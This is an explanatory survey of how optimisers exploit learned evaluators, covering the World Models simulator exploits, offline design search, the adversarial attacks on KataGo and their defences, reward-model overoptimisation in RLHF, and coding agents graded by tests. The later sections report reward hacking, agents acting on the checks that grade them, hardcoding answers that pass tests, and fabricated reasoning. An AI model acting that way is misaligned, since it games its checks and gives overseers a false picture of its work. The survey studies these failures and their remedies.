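Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a video game without letting it practise on the game itself. They used a level of VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. In this level, the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 runs.

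Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network, called M, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, based on the current numbers, the agent's action and a memory of earlier frames. Feeding M's predictions back into it as inputs let it simulate the game on its own. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to keep the agent alive as long as possible in the simulation.

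In some runs of early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. In others, it moved in a way that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Survival was the right objective, so this was an implementation error in which M predicted things that would not happen.

Ha and Schmidhuber point to two causes. M had learned only from recordings of random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. If M wrongly predicted safety in such a situation, evolution favoured the controllers that went there. The controller also received M's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This made it easier to find movements that steered the memory into a state without fireballs.

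Their remedy was to make the imitation more random. M produces a probability distribution with several peaks, one of which might correspond to a monster shooting and another to the monster standing still, and the simulation draws the next frame from this distribution. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a very low temperature, the simulation never drew from the peak at which monsters shoot, so the controller could do anything and survive. At a higher temperature, the same movement could lead to different results, which made M's errors harder to exploit.

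| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time survived 820. The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imitation therefore did no better than random play in the real game, while the one trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the top leaderboard entry.

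The extra randomness made the imitation harder than the real game. Fireballs moved erratically, and the agent sometimes died without having made a mistake. By a temperature of 1.30, this had begun to lower the real score, although the agent's results also became more consistent. Choosing the temperature is also difficult, because the setting that scores highest in the imitation is not the best one for the real game. Finding the best one requires testing in the real game. This is easy with Doom, but people often want a learned simulator because trying things in reality is expensive or dangerous.

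Randomness also leaves M as inaccurate as before. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repairing M more directly by letting the trained controller play the real game, adding the recordings to M's training data, and repeating the process. M then learns about the situations the controller steers towards. Their own tasks were simple enough to need only one round.

### Why design search leaves the data

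Laboratories keep records of designs they have tested, such as molecules, proteins or robot bodies, with a measured quality for each. Since new tests are expensive, researchers train a network f̂ to predict the quality of a design x and then look for the x with the highest prediction. This is called offline model-based optimisation, "offline" because the search runs no new experiments. The usual method is gradient ascent, which changes the design a little at a time in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

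next x = x + η∇f̂(x)

Here ∇f̂(x) is that direction and η sets the size of the step.

An example with one variable shows what goes wrong. Suppose a glue with x units of an additive has a strength of 10x − x², and a laboratory has tested amounts spread evenly between 0 and 3 units. The straight line that best fits the results is 7x + 1.5, which is off by at most 1.5 within the tested range.

| Units of additive | Predicted strength | True strength |
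|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 36.5 | 25 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 16 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 0 |

The search starts from the best glue tested so far, which has 3 units of additive, and adds more because the line slopes upwards. The glue improves up to 5 units, then gets weaker with every step while the prediction keeps rising. At 10 units it does not stick at all.

A neural network can fit curves as well as straight lines, but ordinary training only penalises errors on the tested designs, so it doesn't directly correct predictions for other designs. Extra variables make this worse, because a design can take thousands of numbers to describe and most combinations of them describe nothing that would work. The working designs form something like a thin sheet in a very large space, and most directions lead off it. The network's predictions will be too high in some of these directions and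 too low in others. As with the optimiser's curse, the search goes where they are too high. Each step also tends to take it further from the data, where the errors are larger.

### Conservative objective models

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training procedure that repeatedly lowers the network's predictions where the search would otherwise go wrong.

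1. Take a design from the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. The network probably overrates the design at the end point.
2. Adjust the network to lower its prediction at the end point and raise its predictions on the data, while still fitting the measured results.

The quantity that training minimises is

½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average prediction at the end points − average prediction on the data)

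Subtracting the average prediction on the data discourages the network from predicting low values everywhere. The number α sets the strength of the correction. If it is too small, the search still ends up at overrated designs, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the two average predictions below a fixed limit.

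In the glue example, this training would bend the line downwards beyond 3 units. The search would then stop well short of 10 units, but it might also stop short of 5, the best amount. Nothing in the data distinguishes a justified high prediction from a mistaken one in the untested range, so the method lowers both.

To find a new design, the search starts from the best one in the data and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays within the region that training covered. Trabucco and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the network does not, on average, overestimate the designs found this way. The proof assumes that true quality varies smoothly, idealises the network, and does not cover longer searches.

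They tested the method on seven tasks, which included finding high-temperature superconductors, fluorescent proteins, bodies for two simulated walking robots, and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true score of the best one. On a normalised average over the tasks, conservative models scored 0.985. Gradient ascent on a single ordinary network scored 0.750, and averaging the predictions of several networks raised this to 0.852, the best result for any rival method. Only the conservative models beat the best design in the data on every task.

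The method's lead depends a good deal on taking the best of 128 designs. The median design averaged 0.590, against 0.574 for the nearest rival. On the hopping task the median design scored 0.375, while the best design already in the data scored 1. Anyone using the method would therefore have to build and test many proposals to find a good one. The "true" score for the superconductors, the proteins and one of the DNA tasks also came from a second trained model instead of a laboratory.

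The evidence that conservative training makes the search more stable is more convincing. Designs found with an ordinary network improved at first, then got worse with further steps, much as the glue did. Stopping at the right step could give good results, but choosing that step requires the true scores, which an offline search does not have. The quality of designs found with conservative models depended much less on the number of steps.

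Researchers have since tried other ways to keep the search near the data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) compares conservative models with several newer methods. One of these, DEMO, uses a diffusion model, a type of generator trained on existing designs, to pull proposals back towards the kinds of designs already tested. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard. It measures how far each proposed wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and sets a fixed limit on that distance. Engineers can easily check this rule, but it also excludes good wings that are unlike any in the data.

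Other methods change what the network learns. Tan and co-authors argue in *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) that networks should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. A search mainly has to compare designs, and a network with a small average error can still put the best few in the wrong order. However, a ranking learned from tested designs is also a guess about designs far from them, so the search must still be limited.

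### How a Go program looks ahead

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network gives promising moves a high probability and estimates the chance of winning from each position.

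The program combines these outputs with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, and at each position along the way it chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of earlier visits to the position, n(a) is the number of those that continued with a, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for promising moves that the program has hardly explored, and shrinks as the program visits them more. When the program reaches a new position, the network estimates the chance of winning there, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move on the path. After a set number of visits, it plays the move it has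 visited most.

Looking ahead corrects some of the network's errors, because the program evaluates a move by the positions that follow it, and the result is usually clearer a few moves later. But if the network makes the same error in all of those positions, averaging its evaluations does not remove the error.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learns by playing against itself, and with a moderate amount of search it is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

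The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program assumes that its opponent will play as it would itself. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it started against an early, weaker version. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

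The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

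They trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically predicts that it will win with more than 99 percent confidence. Often the prediction changes only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group. The attack also works on KataGo without the patch:

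| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already far better than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end home computers. More search therefore helps, but 2,400 times as much still leaves KataGo losing most of its games. (The last two rates come from only 50 games each.)

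The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Humans can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The weakness is evidently general, since an attack that relied on one memorised sequence of moves would not carry over to other programs in this way.

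In *World Models* and in design search, the system's own optimiser finds the evaluator's errors, whereas in Go an outside adversary looked for them. KataGo's search may somewhat favour moves that its network overrates, but it still plays superhuman Go against normal opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness in that time. Their result shows that an evaluator can be excellent in ordinary use and still contain large errors that a dedicated search can find, but not that a planner would come across such errors without an opponent steering it towards them.

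A planner that searches for the highest prediction is in some ways more like the adversary than like KataGo, because it too can reach inputs unlike any in the training data. But the adversary was too weak to win except by exploiting KataGo's errors, whereas a planner can also get a high prediction by finding a good plan. How often it exploits errors rather than finding good plans depends on how common such plans are and how widely it searches.

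### Three attempts to defend Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far better than humans, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules settle who has won. The people training a Go program therefore always know the true result, whereas protein designers and developers who train language models with a reward model seldom do.

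KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence in December 2022 with adversarial training, which adds inputs that an attacker has found to the training data. At first, 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games started from positions with a ring, and later a few tenths of a percent did. This soon protected it against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against versions with more than twice as much adversarial training, and their adversary won with a larger, oblong ring.

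They also found an attack that does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently relying on a recapture that is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves that are illegal for this reason.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its practice games against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, provided it used some search. New adversaries still defeated it by varying the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human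 defender.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With a lot of search, it played at about the level of the best humans, and their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman. It still had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games against it when it used 512 visits.

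| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
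| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The paper's headline win rates are higher, at 92 percent against the first defence and 90 percent against the second, because attackers do better when the defended program searches less. The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and the elongated ring almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, even with more training. But training an attacker still took much less computation than training the program it defeated. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games needed less than 5 percent as much as its opponent.

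These results rule out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays against an opponent with the same blind spots, but they did not test a program trained another way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They also think a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, but finding them would take a lot of computation. The attacking half of their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defending half.

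Conservative objective models also use a form of adversarial training, and they did better than the defended Go programs partly because their task was easier. Their developers choose the search that the network has to withstand, and can limit it to 50 steps from a known design. The Go programs faced adversaries that trained after the defence was complete and could try any legal strategy. Adversarial training therefore looks more promising for a planner whose search the developers control than for a system that strangers can attack.

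Developers can also easily overrate a defence by testing it against the wrong attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which is not about Go, trained agents with six defences and tested each against 432 learned attackers that differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 percent of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 percent against another. A developer who tests a new defence only with attackers that beat an older one may therefore miss the attackers that would beat the new one.

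## Training language models against a learned reward model

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then optimise the language model to produce answers that score highly. When they use reinforcement learning for this second step, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in design search, optimisation can lead to answers that are unlike the reward model's training data and whose scores are much too high.

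### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect two answers to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, and repeat this thousands of times. They then take a copy of a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

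1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

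Reward models make many mistakes even on familiar kinds of answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters to judge summaries of Reddit posts. In 66 to 71 percent of cases, the models picked the summary that people had preferred. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report that human annotators typically agree with one another in only 60 to 75 percent of cases.

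Specification errors and implementation errors can be separated here, though less easily than in a route planner. If the objective is to give the answer that raters would prefer, a reward model that mispredicts their preferences is an implementation error. If raters prefer answers that only look right, the objective is wrong, and even a perfect reward model would not fix this specification error.

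### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is to draw n answers from the language model and return the one with the highest score. This is direct optimisation, and it leaves the language model itself unchanged. Its answers nevertheless come from a different distribution than before, and researchers measure the change by the KL divergence. For a new policy π and an original model π_ref,

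KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), over answers y drawn from π

The logarithm is the natural one, and the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that the original model would seldom give. For best-of-n sampling it satisfies

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, log n is about 2.77 and 15/16 is about 0.94, so the divergence is at most about 1.84 nats. Even with 1,000 draws, the divergence is at most about 5.9 nats.

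The formula follows from ranking the answers. Let F be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. F is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density nFⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n draws. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1) log F. For the winning answer, log F averages −1/n, which gives the expression above.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The expression's derivation assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. If a model says "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, sampling can at most make it always give one of those answers, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. Long answers rarely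 repeat, so for them the expression is close to the exact divergence.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling requires n answers to every question for as long as the system is in use. Reinforcement learning does the work in advance by training the language model to give high-scoring answers at the first attempt. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

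E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts x and over answers y drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kinds that the reward model scores fairly accurately.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The best policy is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β = 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7. When β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a one-point error in the reward model can decide which answer users see.

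Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers. Developers approximate it, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the penalty applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) and the reward model's score is added only at the last one.

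The penalty does not correct the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it discourages good changes to the language model as well as bad ones, even though developers want the model to move away from its starting point where doing so improves it.

### The gold evaluator and two curves

Researchers had often seen answers get worse under heavy optimisation, but measuring the effect would have required human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and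 checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gold score as a function of the distance d = √KL, with the original model's score set to zero.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty). Roughly, α describes how much the first steps help and β how quickly the help runs out. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

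| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The curve for reinforcement learning has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks where log d = α/β − 1, at a height of βd, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

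The best-of-n curve was chosen after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curves describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with the highest proxy score of the three and a gold score of 0.55.

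Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and β fell smoothly enough with size to predict the peak score. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. A smaller β makes the peak higher and puts it further away, so the language model can be optimised more before its gold score starts to fall. Training the reward model on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

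Two other results were more surprising. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

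Reinforcement learning reached a similar gold score to best-of-n sampling only at a far higher KL divergence from the initial model. The same KL limit therefore allows quite different amounts of exploitation under the two methods, so a developer cannot assume that a limit that is safe for one is safe for the other.

If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, as in the example of the optimiser's curse, they would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model may then produce answers far longer than any in the data.

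The gold model makes the measurement possible but also limits it. It is a network of the same type as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment also does not include raters who are mistaken about what they see. As an example of such a mistake, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. They also expected that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which their own models could not do.

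The models are small by current standards, so the coefficients are mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so doing without one does not avoid the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats reward hacking as a central concern in RLHF and advises developers to check the final system against human judgements kept out of training.

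### When small changes are not safe

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some kinds of reward-model error, a language model can exploit its reward model a great deal even when a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

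Suppose the original model's answers exceed a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the extreme rewards are all errors. A new policy gives the answers with extreme rewards slightly more often and otherwise behaves as before.

| Reward of the extreme answers | Frequency in the original model | Frequency in the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
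| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The last policy gains a hundred times as much reward as the first, with a smaller divergence. By moving further into the tail, a policy can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's true value stays about the same as the original model's, because nearly all its answers are the same. If the probability of the proxy reward exceeding t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, gaining 10 points by this method would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however extreme the answers were.

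Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. More optimisation helps in this case, even though the reward model is wrong about every answer.

Independence is a strong condition, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normally distributed and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large, normally distributed errors about mediocre ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields mediocre answers, because large errors on mediocre answers are more common than exceptional answers.

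The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL, which could still bring real improvement. They worry more about setups that hold KL fixed, because a policy could then keep raising its reward by making rare exploits more extreme.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 answers written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then used an optimiser to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would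 have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was useless for the kind of exploit in the table. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, but no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible sequences.

If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, because the features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. Padding would be an example. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked.

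Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it creates a new specification error if extreme outcomes matter, as they do to a stock trader. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead replace KL divergence with one that grows faster when rare answers become common. The other approach is to improve the evaluator.

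### Ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one model wrongly scores highly will probably not score highly on the others. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree.

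They copied Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and in some runs mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single reward model, and by about 75 percent when labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, because one very high score can still raise an average.

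Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Coste and colleagues removed it by adding a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times larger to do the same, and this noticeably lowered the final score. So even if the penalty does little by itself, it works well with a better evaluator.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five separate pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a network learns from a large body of general text. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run shared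 many errors and scored each other's top-ranked answers too highly. Ensembles drawn from different runs therefore did better, but few developers will pay to pretrain a model five times.

Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Each ensemble's reward models had all learned these errors from the same comparisons, so they did not disagree about them. Coste and colleagues' results were stronger, probably in part because they used a gold model, whose preferences may be easier for another network to learn than human ones.

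Ensembles also take more computation, because every member has to score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this computation by giving one network three output layers, and obtained gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. The test again used a gold network, so it does not show whether three output layers on one network would miss the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in models with shared pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists ensembles and penalties for uncertain rewards among the practical remedies.

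A newer method, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), gives a reward less weight when several value networks disagree about an action, and also when human annotators' ratings of it vary widely. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with the comparison methods. That figure comes from small grid worlds with simulated annotators, and Singha's other tests used simulated walking and hopping robots, so the results are weak evidence about language models. The method also assumes that errors are larger where uncertainty is higher, but an evaluator can be certain and wrong, as KataGo's ring weakness shows.

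### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also stop training partway, collect comparisons of the language model's new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how much this should help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, adding up their gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score, or 1.39βd for four rounds. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. It cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

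Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same KL with every method they tried for combining the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

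The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, rather than only the latest round, and restarting each round from the original language model. A language model that continued from its previous state often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Averaging the successive reward models gave no clear benefit with the smaller reward models, but came close to the best method with the larger ones.

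In this experiment the gold model's labels for new answers were correct by definition, but human raters might be fooled by new answers in the same way as by the old ones. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that language models and evaluators which adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Wolf and colleagues' results show that refreshing can correct a reward model whose scores no longer match the labels, but their experiment cannot test whether refreshing corrects errors in the labels themselves.

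*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the language model's internal activations as an extra input. The paper gives an example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. It then compares the activations for eight over-optimised answers with those for eight normal ones and finds clear differences. A reward model could use these differences to detect exploitation that is hard to see in the text, but sixteen answers are too few to show how reliable the signal is.

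### AI judges and checkable answers

More comparisons make a better reward model, but human judgements are expensive, so developers can use another language model as the judge instead. According to Wang and colleagues, this replaces the human raters' errors with the judge's, and the trained model may learn to write in whatever style the judge favours. Using a model as the judge therefore helps most where it is better than the available raters. A second judge from the same model family may not reveal these problems.

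A program can check the results of some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. Checking only the final answer gives no credit for length, tone or apologies, so it rules out the most familiar ways of exploiting a reward model. But it also gives full credit for a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that training on such rewards can therefore encourage models to guess or fabricate their reasoning. A developer who cares only about the final answer may accept this, but one who wants to rely on the reasoning needs someone to read it.

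## Coding agents graded by automatic tests

Code suits automatic checking particularly well because programmers already write tests for their own software. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Developers now train language models on many programming tasks and reward them when the tests pass, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models work as agents, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps before the final check. They can often access the tests, and sometimes the software that runs them.

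### What tests check and what they leave out

In a typical training task, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a fault. When it finishes, an evaluator runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. This needs no human raters and avoids the familiar ways of exploiting a reward model, such as padding answers. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits large-scale reinforcement learning, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with improving reasoning and producing agents that can carry out long sequences of actions. It adds that such agents can act on the environments that evaluate them, whereas a chatbot could only mislead its evaluator with text.

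Tests check a program on only a few inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests use 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that stores the right answers for those four years passes but is useless for any other year. Tests also rarely measure whether code is secure or readable, or how the agent arrived at it.

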